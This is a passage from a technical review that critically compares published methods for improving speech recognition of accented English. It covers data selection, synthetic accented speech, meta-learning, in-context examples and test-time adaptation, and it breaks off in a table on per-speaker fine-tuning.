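AccentFold selects the 20 accents most similar to the target accent. Averaged over the 41 targets, the word error rate was 33.2% with AccentFold, 34.8% with the 20 geographically nearest accents, and 36.7% with 20 random ones. The reported 4.6% gain is relative to the geographic selection, a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

Some of that gain may come from the amount of speech, not its accent. Choosing 20 accents does not fix the number of recordings, since AfriSpeech-200 has 15,407 Yoruba recordings but only 112 from speakers of Borana, a Kenyan language. A random draw of 20 accents leaves out Yoruba about 72% of the time. Many of the unseen accents are Nigerian, as are most of the largest groups in the training set, so selecting similar accents may also tend to select large ones. A fairer test would give each method the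 same number of hours of speech.

It is also unclear what the 33.2% measures. Owodunni and colleagues write in one place that they tested each model only on its target accent, and in another that they tested every model on all 108 accents in the test set. The results fit the second description better, because error rates on single accents in this collection range from about 13% to over 40% after fine-tuning, but AccentFold's 41 results have a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. If the test set was the same each time, the experiment shows which 20 accents best prepare a recogniser for African English in general, and is weaker evidence about the Fante speakers.

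The advantage also shrinks as the budget grows. In a test on Bini, the choice of accents mattered less as the team included more, because two large selections from the same 71 accents overlap heavily.

AccentFold also needs some recordings of the target accent to give it a vector, even though the method is meant for accents the company cannot record. In the experiment, these recordings came from the test set. They need no transcripts, so a few clips from the web might be enough. The candidate accents need vectors too, and in the experiment the network had already learned from transcribed speech in all 71. A company starting without any recordings would have to collect a short sample of each accent before deciding which ones to record more fully.

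The vectors can also help check the accent labels that speakers choose for themselves. Eleven Nigerians gave their accent as "English", and their recordings fell among those of speakers from the south-east. Recordings of people who reported both Igbo and Yoruba accents fell between the two groups. But some accents in AfriSpeech-200 have only one speaker, so their vectors describe that person's voice and microphone as much as the accent.

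### More people or more hours?

A developer also has to decide how to divide the hours among speakers. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, trained recognisers on American audiobook readers and tested them on six second-language accents, including Hindi. With five hours of training speech in total, the character error rate (CER) was 17.3% with five speakers, 15.9% with ten and 15.7% with fifteen. With one speaker, the CER on the unseen accents stayed at about 20% as the recordings increased to 40 hours, although it kept falling on American speech.

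They then took 20 speakers with an hour of speech each and replaced up to four of the Americans with Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand speakers, which made little difference. The result does not contradict AccentFold, because none of the added accents is much like Hindi-accented or Vietnamese-accented English, and each had only one speaker. It does suggest that a small budget is better spent on recruiting more people than on adding accents just for variety.

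### Speech that the recogniser finds difficult

Often the recordings already exist and transcribing them is the expensive part. A common idea is to transcribe the clips the recogniser is least certain about, since it should learn the most from those.

In *Advancing African-Accented English Speech Recognition*, Dossou (2023) measured uncertainty by running each clip through the recogniser ten times, randomly switching off a tenth of the recogniser's internal values each time. If the error rates of the ten transcripts vary a lot, the recogniser is uncertain about the clip. Dossou first fine-tuned on 30% of the AfriSpeech-200 training clips, then added the most uncertain remaining clips in three rounds, up to about 60–65% of the full set. The table gives the WER for XLSR-53.

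| Test sentences | All the training clips (Dossou's baseline) | Random clips | Most uncertain clips | Most uncertain clips, machine transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 23.6% | 11.1% | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| Clinical | 30.8% | 35.7% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Both | 29.5% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |

Dossou's random subset is a fairer comparison than the baseline, which comes from Olatunji and colleagues' original study. On general sentences, the baseline WER is more than twice what Dossou got from a random subset of the same clips. Discarding a third of the data at random cannot halve the error rate, so the training settings or the scoring must have differed. Compared with the random subset, choosing uncertain clips lowered WER by 1 point on general sentences, 4 on the mixture and 11 on clinical sentences.

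Dossou gives random-choice results only for this model. For another model, HuBERT, selecting uncertain clips did worse than the baseline on general sentences (19.0% against 17.4%) and on the mixture (24.5% against 23.7%), although Dossou writes that the method beats the baselines for every model and domain.

The main version of the method doesn't save any transcription work either, because it scores the ten transcripts against the correct one. The version in the last column does, because it compares the ten transcripts with one another and trains on the one closest to the rest. Its results are within a point of the main version's, so it is more useful.

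### Speech that resembles the target

Uncertainty did worse in an earlier test on Indian accents. Kothawade, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *DITTO*, started with 20 untranscribed clips of the target accent and searched a large mixed pool for clips that sound like them. They described each clip by 39 numbers that summarise its average frequency content. If *T* is the set of target clips, *S* the set of chosen clips and *s* the similarity between two clips, their best all-round method maximises

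$$I(S;T)=\sum_{i\in T}\max_{j\in S}s_{ij}+\sum_{j\in S}\max_{i\in T}s_{ij}$$

The first sum is high when every target clip closely matches at least one chosen clip, so the chosen clips have to cover the whole range of the target speech. The second is high when every chosen clip resembles some target clip, which keeps out irrelevant speech. A program repeatedly adds the clip that raises the total most until the transcription budget runs out.

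The budget here was 20.5 minutes, and the recogniser was QuartzNet, trained only on LibriSpeech. The table below shows the WER on each accent. Most of the accents come from IndicTTS, a set of studio recordings of Indian speakers.

| Target accent | Untuned | Random clips | Most uncertain clips | Clips similar to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 12.5% | 11.9% | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Hindi | 11.1% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
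| Malayalam | 19.5% | 16.8% | 16.9% | 13.6% |
| Assamese | 27.1% | 21.5% | 26.4% | 18.7% |
| Manipuri | 53.1% | 44.8% | 48.4% | 39.9% |
| Hindi (L2-ARCTIC) | 18.1% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 15.4% |

Choosing clips similar to the target speech beat random choice every time. Choosing clips the recogniser was uncertain about was often no better than random, and on the Hindi speakers of L2-ARCTIC it left the recogniser slightly worse than before tuning. A recogniser can be uncertain about a clip for many reasons, and training on a clip in some other difficult accent does little to improve recognition of the target accent. Dossou's whole pool was African English, which may be why choosing by uncertainty worked better there.

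The headline saving, 18 minutes of transcription instead of 80 for the same gain, is for the Assamese accent. But IndicTTS has one speaker for each accent in this experiment, so finding clips similar to the Assamese target meant finding clips of the same person in the same studio, and the recogniser adapted to that voice as well as the accent. L2-ARCTIC is a harder test because it has four speakers per accent, but the same four appear in both the training pool and the test set.

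A region usually has more than one accent, and a method that selects only for similarity can use its whole budget on one of them. When Kothawade and colleagues targeted Assamese and Rajasthani together, a simpler formula that adds up all the similarities chose only Rajasthani clips. The formula above chose a quarter Assamese clips, and it split the budget almost evenly between Assamese and Malayalam. But when they paired Rajasthani with Manipuri, the accent that most needed help, Manipuri got only 2.7% of the clips, and its WER was 47.2%, against 42.5% with random selection. The Manipuri clips were less similar to one another by this measure, so adding one raised the total less.

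### Letting a machine write the transcripts

If a recogniser also transcribes the chosen speech, transcription costs almost nothing, but the recogniser's mistakes become training targets. Lei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation*, tested this on 30,000 IndicTTS clips with a recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0. Its WER was 12.0% before tuning, 10.5% after tuning on human transcripts, and 12.5% after tuning on its own unfiltered transcripts. Tuning a weaker recogniser on its own unfiltered transcripts raised its WER from 14.9% to 30.1%.

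To filter the transcripts, the team generated as many as 28 versions of each one by changing the pitch or speed of the audio and adding noise to the model's weights. A small network estimated the WER of each version, and another model measured how well its meaning matched the audio. They kept a clip only if one version was clearly better than the original. With about 1,500 of the 30,000 clips, the wav2vec 2.0 recogniser reached a WER of 10.9%, close to the result with all the human transcripts.

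Filtering made little difference with a better recogniser, Alibaba's Paraformer. Unfiltered transcripts of the whole pool gave a WER of 6.9%, compared with 7.1% for a selected sixth of the speech and 7.2% for random subsets of the same length.

Accurate transcripts don't make up for poorly matched speech. Lei and colleagues also tried to improve recognition of the accents in L2-ARCTIC with recordings from VCTK, whose speakers are mostly British and other first-language English speakers. Even with human transcripts, the wav2vec 2.0 recogniser's WER rose from 15.3% to 16.4%.

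### Choosing speech for its names

Recognisers often fail on names, so a developer might select recordings for what people say instead of how they sound. *Beyond WER* describes how Stimuler, a language-learning company in Bengaluru, tried this on conversations from its app. Its staff searched existing transcripts for signs of a name, such as two capitalised words in a row, an acronym, a title like "Dr", or a capital in the middle of a sentence. This raised the share of recordings with a name from about a quarter to about three quarters. They then trained a LoRA correction for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on 9,000 recordings from each of three regions. These are the results for India.

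| System | WER | Names correct | "Um" and "uh" kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, untuned | 11.0% | 65.3% | 5.3% |
| Whisper | 9.6% | 78.6% | 1.6% |
| Universal-3-Pro (AssemblyAI) | 7.2% | 78.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, tuned on random speech | 6.5% | 74.4% | 87.9% |
| Qwen, tuned on speech with names | 6.0% | 79.5% | 76.8% |

Almost all of the drop in WER, from 11.0% to 6.5%, came from tuning on any speech from the app. Choosing recordings with names cut WER by another half a point and improved recognition of names by 5.1 points. The paper's text gives the gain on names as 4.19 points, without explaining the difference.

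Several things make the tuned models look better than they are. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts for both training and testing, and people checked only 250 per region. Tuning therefore trained Qwen to transcribe in Gemini's style, which the other systems were not trained to do. The transcripts also include filler words, so Whisper is penalized for dropping nearly all of them. On Indian names, the best tuned model was less than a point ahead of Whisper, and the one tuned on random speech was 4 points behind. Nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment because the recordings are private.

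The search would also miss the names that recognisers get most wrong, because a transcript that has "go chuck" for "Ogochukwu" contains no capital letter to find.

### How to make synthetic accented speech

With a text-to-speech system, or synthesiser, a developer starts from the text, so every recording comes with a correct transcript. Most current systems take the text, a short sample of the voice to copy, and a tag for the language. Developers have several ways of adding an accent:

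- They can train the synthesiser on accented recordings. Ogun, Owodunni and colleagues (2024), in *1000 African Voices*, built one that speaks English in 86 African accents.
- They can give a multilingual synthesiser English text with the wrong language tag. The Hindi tag produces something like an Indian accent, a shortcut that *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* (2025) uses for comparison.
- They can change the pronunciations before synthesis. Lertpetchpun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free L2-Accented Speech Generation*, combine rules for sound changes with a multilingual synthesiser and need no accented recordings.

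In *Accent Vector*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (March 2026) changed a synthesiser's weights to give it an accent. They fine-tuned XTTS-v2, a multilingual synthesiser, on 27 hours of Hindi speech labelled as English, so the model learned to connect its English tag with Hindi sounds and rhythm. The resulting change in the weights is the accent vector, a task vector like those engineers use to limit forgetting. Adding it to the original weights makes the model speak English with a Hindi accent, and multiplying the vector by a number between 0 and 1 controls the accent's strength.

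Sixteen listeners living in the United States chose the right accent from the seven tested in 78.5% of their answers on the Hindi-accented samples, nearly as often as for American ones (80.0%). An automatic accent classifier gave the South Asian label a probability of only 24.2%, up from 2.2% without the vector. Whisper-medium's WER on the Hindi-accented speech was 10.4%, and it rose as the accent got stronger. Some of that rise must come from worse sound, because the speech's estimated naturalness fell at the same time. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues did not train a recogniser on the speech, so its value as training data is unknown.

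### Training on synthetic Indian English

Nespoli, Barreda and Naylor (2024) give the clearest measurements of what synthetic speech adds, in *Zero Shot Text to Speech Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Their starting recogniser, trained on LibriSpeech, had a WER of 22.2% on a test set of Indian English. To simulate a shortage of real speech, they kept only part of their 14 hours of Indian training speech and filled the gap with synthetic speech. The synthesiser, YourTTS, copied the voices of three Indian speakers. They used two versions of it, the public model and one trained further on 1.5 hours of speech from those three speakers.

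| Real speech | Real only | With synthetic speech (public model) | With synthetic speech (further trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 hours | 13.3% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 hours | 11.8% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| 7 hours | 10.5% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 10.5 hours | 9.7% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| 12.6 hours | 9.5% | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| 14 hours | 8.3% | – | – |

Synthetic speech lowered the WER at every level, by 1 to 2.3 points. None of the mixtures matched the 14 hours of real speech, though the one with 12.6 real hours came close.

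Synthetic speech alone barely helped. With 1.4 hours from the further-trained synthesiser, the WER fell from 22.2% to 21.1%, whereas 1.4 hours of real speech lowered it to 13.3%. Increasing the synthetic speech to 12.6 hours raised the WER to 24.2%, and with the public synthesiser it rose to 31.5%. Nespoli and colleagues think the recogniser overfitted to the synthetic voices and lost what it had learned from real ones.

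The method did not carry over to ten accents at once, where adding synthetic speech to the real speech raised the average WER from 6.3% to 6.8%. The real recordings came from smartphones, and the team suspects that a synthesiser trained on them produces poorer speech.

### How much of the gain comes from the accent?

Synthetic speech also adds new sentences and new variation in sound, and either could help even if the speech had no accent. *Improving Accented Speech Recognition using Data Augmentation based on Unsupervised Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Do, Imai and colleagues, 2024) includes a comparison that helps separate these effects. The tests used the Edinburgh corpus of video calls between friends and a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. The accented recordings came from L2-ARCTIC and a collection of British and Irish accents.

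| Speech added to LibriSpeech | WER on the Edinburgh calls |
|---|---|
| None | 35.1% |
| 58 hours of real accented speech, machine transcripts | 34.6% |
| 58 hours of real accented speech, human transcripts | 33.4% |
| 250 hours of synthetic speech without the accents | 33.8% |
| 250 hours of synthetic accented speech, synthesiser trained on machine transcripts | 33.2% |
| 250 hours of synthetic accented speech, synthesiser trained on human transcripts | 33.0% |

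Synthetic speech without the accents gained 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 to 2.1 points for the accented versions, so at most about a third of the gain came from the accents.

The results also suggest that machine transcripts are more useful for training a synthesiser than for training the recogniser directly. About a tenth of the words in the transcripts were wrong, and training the recogniser on them gained only half a point. When Do and colleagues trained a synthesiser on the same transcripts and had it read new text, the gain was 1.9 points. The recogniser then learned from speech with correct transcripts, since the synthesiser had read from them. All these gains are small compared with the effect of the choice of recogniser, since Whisper's WER on the test part of this corpus is 19.7%.

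Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, tested the role of the accent more directly. They adapted a synthesiser to an Indian speaker using ten sentences, about 36 seconds of speech. A language model then edited the pronunciation of American sentences, for example by changing the "w" in "will" to a "v". For comparison, they replaced the same share of sounds, 19%, with random ones. Whisper-small got 47.2% of the words wrong on speech with the random changes, against 14.8% with the realistic ones.

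The garbled speech was almost as good for training. Even using the sounds that phoneticians had marked in real Indian recordings gave a result within about a point of using random ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from teaching the recogniser to tolerate any change in pronunciation, which is useful but can't teach it a particular accent.

The table compares 500 synthetic sentences with real ones, both in the first speaker's voice. The recogniser was a small wav2vec 2.0 model.

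| Indian speaker in the test | Untuned | Synthetic, realistic changes | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.4% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Second | 25.3% | 14.6% | 10.5% |
| Third | 26.1% | 17.1% | 11.4% |

Synthetic speech gave half to three quarters of the gain from real speech, and the gain carried over to people whose voices the synthesiser had never copied. That is a much better result than Nespoli and colleagues got without real speech, but L2-ARCTIC's short, clean sentences are more like synthesiser output than smartphone recordings are.

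Synthetic speech helped only when there was very little real speech. With three real sentences, adding 500 synthetic ones lowered the WER from 19.5% to 16.8%, but from about eight real sentences on, the recogniser did better without the synthetic ones. For Korean English, the turning point was about 25 real sentences. Halychanskyi and colleagues kept the number of synthetic sentences at 500, so they far outnumbered the real ones, and a smaller number might have gone on helping.

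### Making synthetic speech messier

Synthetic speech is usually cleaner than phone calls. *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes et al., 2026) studied this with 54 hours of English calls to banks. It did not look at accents, but its recogniser, which uses a large language model as its decoder, is closer to current designs than the models in the accent studies. Training on all the real calls gave a WER of 8.7%. Adding an equal amount of synthetic speech did not change this, but when the echo of real rooms was added to that speech first, the WER fell to 8.0%. The echo also lowered the synthetic speech's score on an automatic measure of naturalness from 4.4 to 1.3 out of 5, below the real calls' 2.1.

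Replacing real calls with synthetic speech was riskier than adding synthetic speech to them. With echo, synthetic speech could replace up to 30% of the real calls without a clear loss in accuracy. WER was 9.3% at 50% replacement and 10.3% at 90%. Without echo, 90% replacement gave a WER of 11.0%, slightly worse than the 10.9% from the model before it was trained on any of the bank calls.

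## How quickly can a recogniser adapt to a new accent?

Some current recognisers can adapt to a new speaker from less than a minute of transcribed speech, without any change to their weights, but the gains are modest. Twelve short examples lowered the word error rate (WER) of Microsoft's Phi-4 on Hindi speakers from 4.0% to 3.5%. An older approach, meta-learning, prepares a model in advance for quick fine-tuning. In its main test on accents, 40 seconds of new speech had no effect, but about an hour of Indian speech lowered the WER by six points.

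### Training a model to be easy to fine-tune

Ordinary fine-tuning starts from whatever weights the developer already has. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed finding starting weights from which a little fine-tuning greatly improves performance. Their method, MAML, does this by including fine-tuning steps in training. They tested it on tasks such as image classification; in speech recognition, each accent serves as a task.

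The program first splits the speech of each training accent *i* into a training part and a held-out part. The inner step fine-tunes a copy of the weights θ on the training part, with step size α:

$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

The outer step measures the loss of each adapted copy on the held-out part. It then moves the original weights in the direction that would have lowered the sum of these losses:

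$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\sum_i\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{held-out}}(\theta_i')$$

The program throws the copies away and repeats the two steps many times. The outer step is expensive because each adapted copy depends on the original weights. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{held-out}}(\theta_i')=\left(I-\alpha\,\nabla^2L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\right)\nabla L_i^{\text{held-out}}(\theta_i')$$

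The bracket contains second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Computing with them takes a lot of time and memory. The first-order shortcut leaves out the bracket and applies the gradient from the adapted copy directly to the original weights.

An example with a single weight *t* shows what this changes. Accent 1 has the loss 0.5t², which is lowest at *t* = 0. Accent 2 has the loss 2(t − 10)², which is lowest at *t* = 10 and has a curve four times as steep. The step size is 0.2, and each accent's held-out speech has the same loss function as its training speech.

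One inner step on accent 1 changes t to 0.8t, which covers a fifth of the distance to the best value. One step on accent 2 shrinks the distance from t − 10 to 0.2(t − 10), which covers four fifths. The summed loss after one step is therefore

$$0.5(0.8t)^2+2\,(0.2(t-10))^2=0.32t^2+0.08(t-10)^2$$

MAML minimises the summed loss after the inner step, which is lowest at t = 2. Joint training pools the accents and minimises the loss before any step, so it settles at t = 8. The first-order version of MAML settles at t = 5, where the two gradients after the inner step, 0.8t and 0.8(t − 10), cancel.

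| Method | Settles at | Summed loss before adapting | Summed loss after one step per accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | t = 8 | 40 | 20.8 |
| MAML | t = 2 | 130 | 6.4 |
| First-order MAML | t = 5 | 62.5 | 10 |

MAML starts near accent 1 because one adaptation step makes little progress on that accent but covers most of the distance to accent 2. This makes MAML much worse than joint training until it adapts. The first-order shortcut loses part of MAML's benefit because it drops a factor of 0.8 for accent 1 and 0.2 for accent 2, which gives accent 2 too much weight. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) reports that longer training does not remove this error.

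Reptile, a method from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018), is simpler still. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for several steps, then moves the original weights part of the way towards the copy's weights. With one inner step, this is the same as joint training. With two steps, it would settle at about t = 7.3 in the example.

### MAML on Common Voice accents

The main test of MAML on English accents is in *Learning Fast Adaptation on Cross-Accented Speech Recognition* (Winata, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2020). They used the first-order version of MAML on a recogniser with 10.2 million weights, fewer than a hundredth as many as Whisper-large-v3. After pretraining the recogniser on LibriSpeech, they trained one version with MAML and another with joint training, both on Common Voice clips from Australia, England, Ireland, New Zealand and the United States. They then fine-tuned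 both versions on accents from other regions. These are the WERs for two of the five test accents.

| Share of the accent's training speech used | India, MAML | India, joint | Africa, MAML | Africa, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 55.4% | 32.6% | 34.6% |
| 5% | 48.7% | 50.5% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 48.6% | 31.1% | 33.1% |
| All | 43.5% | 46.6% | 29.8% | 31.6% |

The percentages in the first column represent different amounts of speech. For India, 5% was about 65 minutes and the whole set about 22 hours. For Africa, 5% was about 11 minutes and the whole set less than 4 hours. Winata and colleagues also tried adapting the model with one to ten clips of about four seconds each, and it did not adapt at all. They tested nothing between 40 seconds and the 5% level.

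Winata and colleagues put MAML's advantage at around 4 points, but most of the margins are between 1 and 3 points in this setting, where the pretraining and test accents come from different regions. MAML did better in all 20 comparisons, which covered five accents and four amounts of speech. MAML with a quarter of an accent's speech also did slightly better than joint training with all of it, which supports another of their claims.

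But it is less clear that MAML made the model adapt faster. In the worked example, MAML starts far behind joint training and overtakes it by adapting, whereas in these results it was ahead before any adaptation. On African speech, its lead was 2.0 points before fine-tuning and 1.9 after, with both models gaining about 3 points. On Singaporean speech, joint training gained more than MAML. MAML's lead grew clearly only on Indian speech, from 0.9 points to 3.0.

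MAML's early lead may come from how it balances accents. American clips make up over 60% of the speech in the five training accents, so joint training learned mostly from Americans if it drew clips at random. MAML's outer step sums over accents, which may have given the smaller ones more weight. If this explains the lead, joint training with balanced accents might have done just as well.

In later work, Singh, Wang and Hou (2022), in *Improved Meta Learning for Low Resource Speech Recognition*, report that MAML training is unstable and converges slowly. They address this by summing the loss after every inner step instead of using only the loss after the last. In a test on Mandarin accents, *A meta learning scheme for fast accent domain expansion* (2023) reports that MAML with some weights frozen had an error rate about 3% lower, in relative terms, than other methods.

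The error rates are also out of date. Winata and colleagues needed 22 hours of Indian speech to reach a word error rate of 43.5%, while Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a rate of 7.8% on other Indian clips from Common Voice without adaptation.

### Mixing accent bases for each utterance

A recogniser can also adjust to an accent without any training on the new speaker. In 2022, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Layer-wise Fast Adaptation for End-to-End Multi-Accent Speech Recognition*, added four small modules, called bases, at the start of a recogniser's encoder. A separate network, trained to identify accents, turns each utterance into a vector *z* of 256 numbers. A small predictor converts *z* into four proportions α₁ to α₄, which add up to 1. The added layer then changes the encoder's input *h* by the weighted sum

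$$A(h,z)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\alpha_k\left(F_k(h)\odot h+G_k(h)\right)$$

Each basis *k* rescales the numbers in *h* through F and shifts them through G. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication number by number. The recogniser adds the result to the original *h*, so it loses no information about the sound. An utterance in an unfamiliar accent gets its own mixture of the four bases. Later multi-accent models with routed experts choose between modules in a similar way.

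Without a constraint, the predictor soon learned to put almost all the weight on one basis for every accent. Gong and colleagues prevented this by sorting the accent vectors into four clusters and penalising the predictor when its weights differed from those clusters. The model then relied mostly on the first basis for American and British speakers, the third for Japanese speakers and the fourth for Indian speakers.

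They tested the system on AESRC2020, which has 20 hours of training speech in each of eight accents, including Indian. Its test set adds Spanish and Canadian accents. The last column below is for the four bases combined with a simpler layer that computes one scaling and one shift directly from *z*.

| Test speech | Original recogniser | Fine-tuned on accents | With accent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
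| Indian | 9.3% | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| Spanish (unseen) | 9.9% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Canadian (unseen) | 5.2% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| All ten accents | 7.6% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 6.3% | 8.7% | 5.3% |

On Indian speech the accent layers did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Their advantage is on LibriSpeech, where fine-tuning made the recogniser much worse and the accent layers made it better. This suggests that the layers do more than adapt to accents, because LibriSpeech is mostly American and its WER fell by a point, about as much as the WER on Indian speech. The extra weights and the information about each voice would probably help on any speech. For unseen accents, the Spanish result is a better test than the Canadian one, because Canadian English is close to the American speech in the training set.

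### Examples in the prompt

Recognisers built on large language models can use a few transcribed recordings as examples, as chatbots use examples in a prompt. The program places one or more recordings, each with its transcript, before the new recording, and the model's weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, gave Phi-4 up to twelve examples, about 50 seconds of speech. None of the examples used the same sentence as the test recording. The table shows the WER for two groups reading short sentences.

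| Examples | Indian speakers (CMU-Arctic) | Hindi speakers (L2-ARCTIC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 1.9% | 3.5% |

A single example made Phi-4 worse on both groups. Roll and colleagues suggest that the model first has to learn the unfamiliar format. Putting "Transcription:" before each transcript made the results with few examples steadier.

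The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 1.2 points (19.7% relative). More than half of that comes from one of the 36 speakers, a Spanish speaker whose WER fell from 63.9% to 41.0%. Without that speaker, the average gain is about 0.6 points.

Roll and colleagues also compared examples from the same speaker with examples from another speaker of the same variety. Same-speaker examples were 1.1 points better when there were four to six of them, and no better when there were ten or more. The researchers interpret this as two stages of adaptation, first to the voice and then to the accent. A simpler possible explanation is that a few runaway transcripts in one of the two conditions caused the whole difference. Such transcripts raised the WER for Korean speakers from about 4% to about 15% at four and five examples, after which it dropped back.

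Choosing the examples well seems to matter more than whose voice they are in, but some of the most striking results are suspect. Zheng, Yegorova and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025), in *TICL*, used Whisper to roughly transcribe the new recording, then searched for examples with similar sentences. Phi-4's WER on L2-ARCTIC fell from 8.5% to 2.9% with one example and to 2.6% with four. But the speakers in L2-ARCTIC all read the same set of sentences. Zheng and colleagues do not mention excluding identical ones, so the most similar example may often have contained the correct transcript.

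In *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2026) measured how much such a leak would help. When the example was the test recording itself with its correct transcript, the WERs of six models fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. They then excluded identical sentences and searched again for similar ones, using each model's first transcript. Every figure below is for L2-ARCTIC, and all the examples come from the speaker in the test recording.

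| Model | No examples | Four random examples | Four examples with similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v2 | 7.8% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 6.7% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Phi-4 | 6.7% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 5.5% | 5.1% | 4.5% |

These gains of 1 to 1.8 points are far smaller than those in *TICL*, which supports the suspicion of a leak.

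Whisper is in this table although it has no large language model. Meng and colleagues joined the example recordings and the new one into a single clip, gave the decoder the example transcripts as if it had already written them, and let it continue with the new recording. Any encoder-decoder model can do this if the joined clip fits within its length limit. Whisper's limit is 30 seconds, enough for four short sentences.

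Random examples from other speakers, who could have any of six first languages, brought no improvement. Examples from other speakers did help in Roll and colleagues' test, where those speakers shared the target speaker's variety. Together, these results suggest that the accent of the examples matters, although neither experiment varied the accent alone.

The gains are smaller on less tidy speech. On recordings of real meetings, examples helped most of the models only slightly, and in one set-up Phi-4 began copying words from the example transcripts into the new ones. In-context learning also needs correct transcripts of the speaker's earlier recordings. A dictation app could get them by asking a new user to read four sentences aloud, but a call centre usually can't do this.

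### Adjusting the weights for each recording

Test-time adaptation needs no transcripts at all. The program changes some of the recogniser's weights using only the recording it is about to transcribe, and usually restores them afterwards. Most methods try to reduce the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible transcripts Y:

$$H=-\sum_{Y}P(Y\mid X)\,\log P(Y\mid X)$$

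If a model gives "thin" a probability of 55% and "tin" 45%, the entropy is 0.69. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. Lowering the entropy makes the model favour one word more strongly. The hope is that the clear words in a recording will guide the adjustment and the adjusted weights will also fit the unclear words.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, applied entropy minimisation to Whisper. An encoder-decoder model like Whisper has far too many possible transcripts to include them all in the calculation, so they estimate the entropy from 16 candidates. They show that the correct gradient has two parts. One makes the model more certain of each word within a candidate, and the other shifts probability towards low-entropy candidates. Earlier methods for such recognisers used only the first part. For each recording,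 their program makes ten small updates to Whisper's normalisation weights, which rescale the signal inside the network.

On L2-ARCTIC, adaptation reduced Whisper-base's WER from 10.4% to 8.6% for Hindi speakers and from 19.4% to 16.2% on average. For two of the six accents, Huang and colleagues also tested a search over 16 candidates with the weights fixed. For Korean speakers, the WER was 14.6% with ordinary decoding, 13.5% with the search and 11.9% with adaptation. For Spanish speakers, the figures were 18.3%, 17.0% and 15.2%. The search alone therefore accounted for about 40% of the gain for these two accents. Adaptation requires generating 16 candidates ten times for each recording.

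Lowering the entropy can increase errors when the model gives a high probability to a bad transcript. Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, added noise to LibriSpeech and selected the 100 recordings on which Whisper-tiny was most confident. Its WER on them was 83.6%, and SUTA, an older entropy method, raised it to 122.4%. Repetition loops may explain much of this, because the model can be highly confident in them and they add many words.

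Their own method uses a separate model, CLAP, to score how well each candidate text matches the sound, and favours the highest-scoring candidates. It lowered the WER on the 100 recordings to 45.2%. On L2-ARCTIC it lowered Whisper-tiny's average WER from 32.1% to 28.2%, but nearly three quarters of the gain came from Arabic and Vietnamese speakers. For Hindi speakers the WER fell only 0.4 points, from 14.6% to 14.2%, while another entropy method, SGEM, lowered it to 12.6%.

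Both accent experiments used the smallest Whisper models, which leave the most errors to fix. Huang and colleagues tested a large Whisper only on noisy speech, where the WER fell from 8.5% to 7.6%. *SLM-TTA* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports gains for speech language models against noise, echo and changes of microphone, but did not test accents. Memory is another obstacle, because most speech methods compute gradients through the encoder, which takes a lot of memory in a large model, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). *E-BATS* (2025) avoids gradients by trying small random changes to a few added vectors and keeping those that work best.

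### A quarter of an hour from one speaker

A person who dictates every day soon produces enough speech for ordinary fine-tuning. In *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, Katkov and Liotta (2026) tested whether a personal model is worth having. They trained a separate LoRA correction for each speaker on 13 to 17 minutes of transcribed speech, and compared these with one shared correction trained on the same recordings from all the selected speakers. On Common Voice, they grouped speakers by how badly Whisper initially transcribed their speech. The table shows how many points each correction cut from Whisper-small's WER.

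| Correction | Hardest tenth of speakers | Middle fifth | Easiest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 8.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
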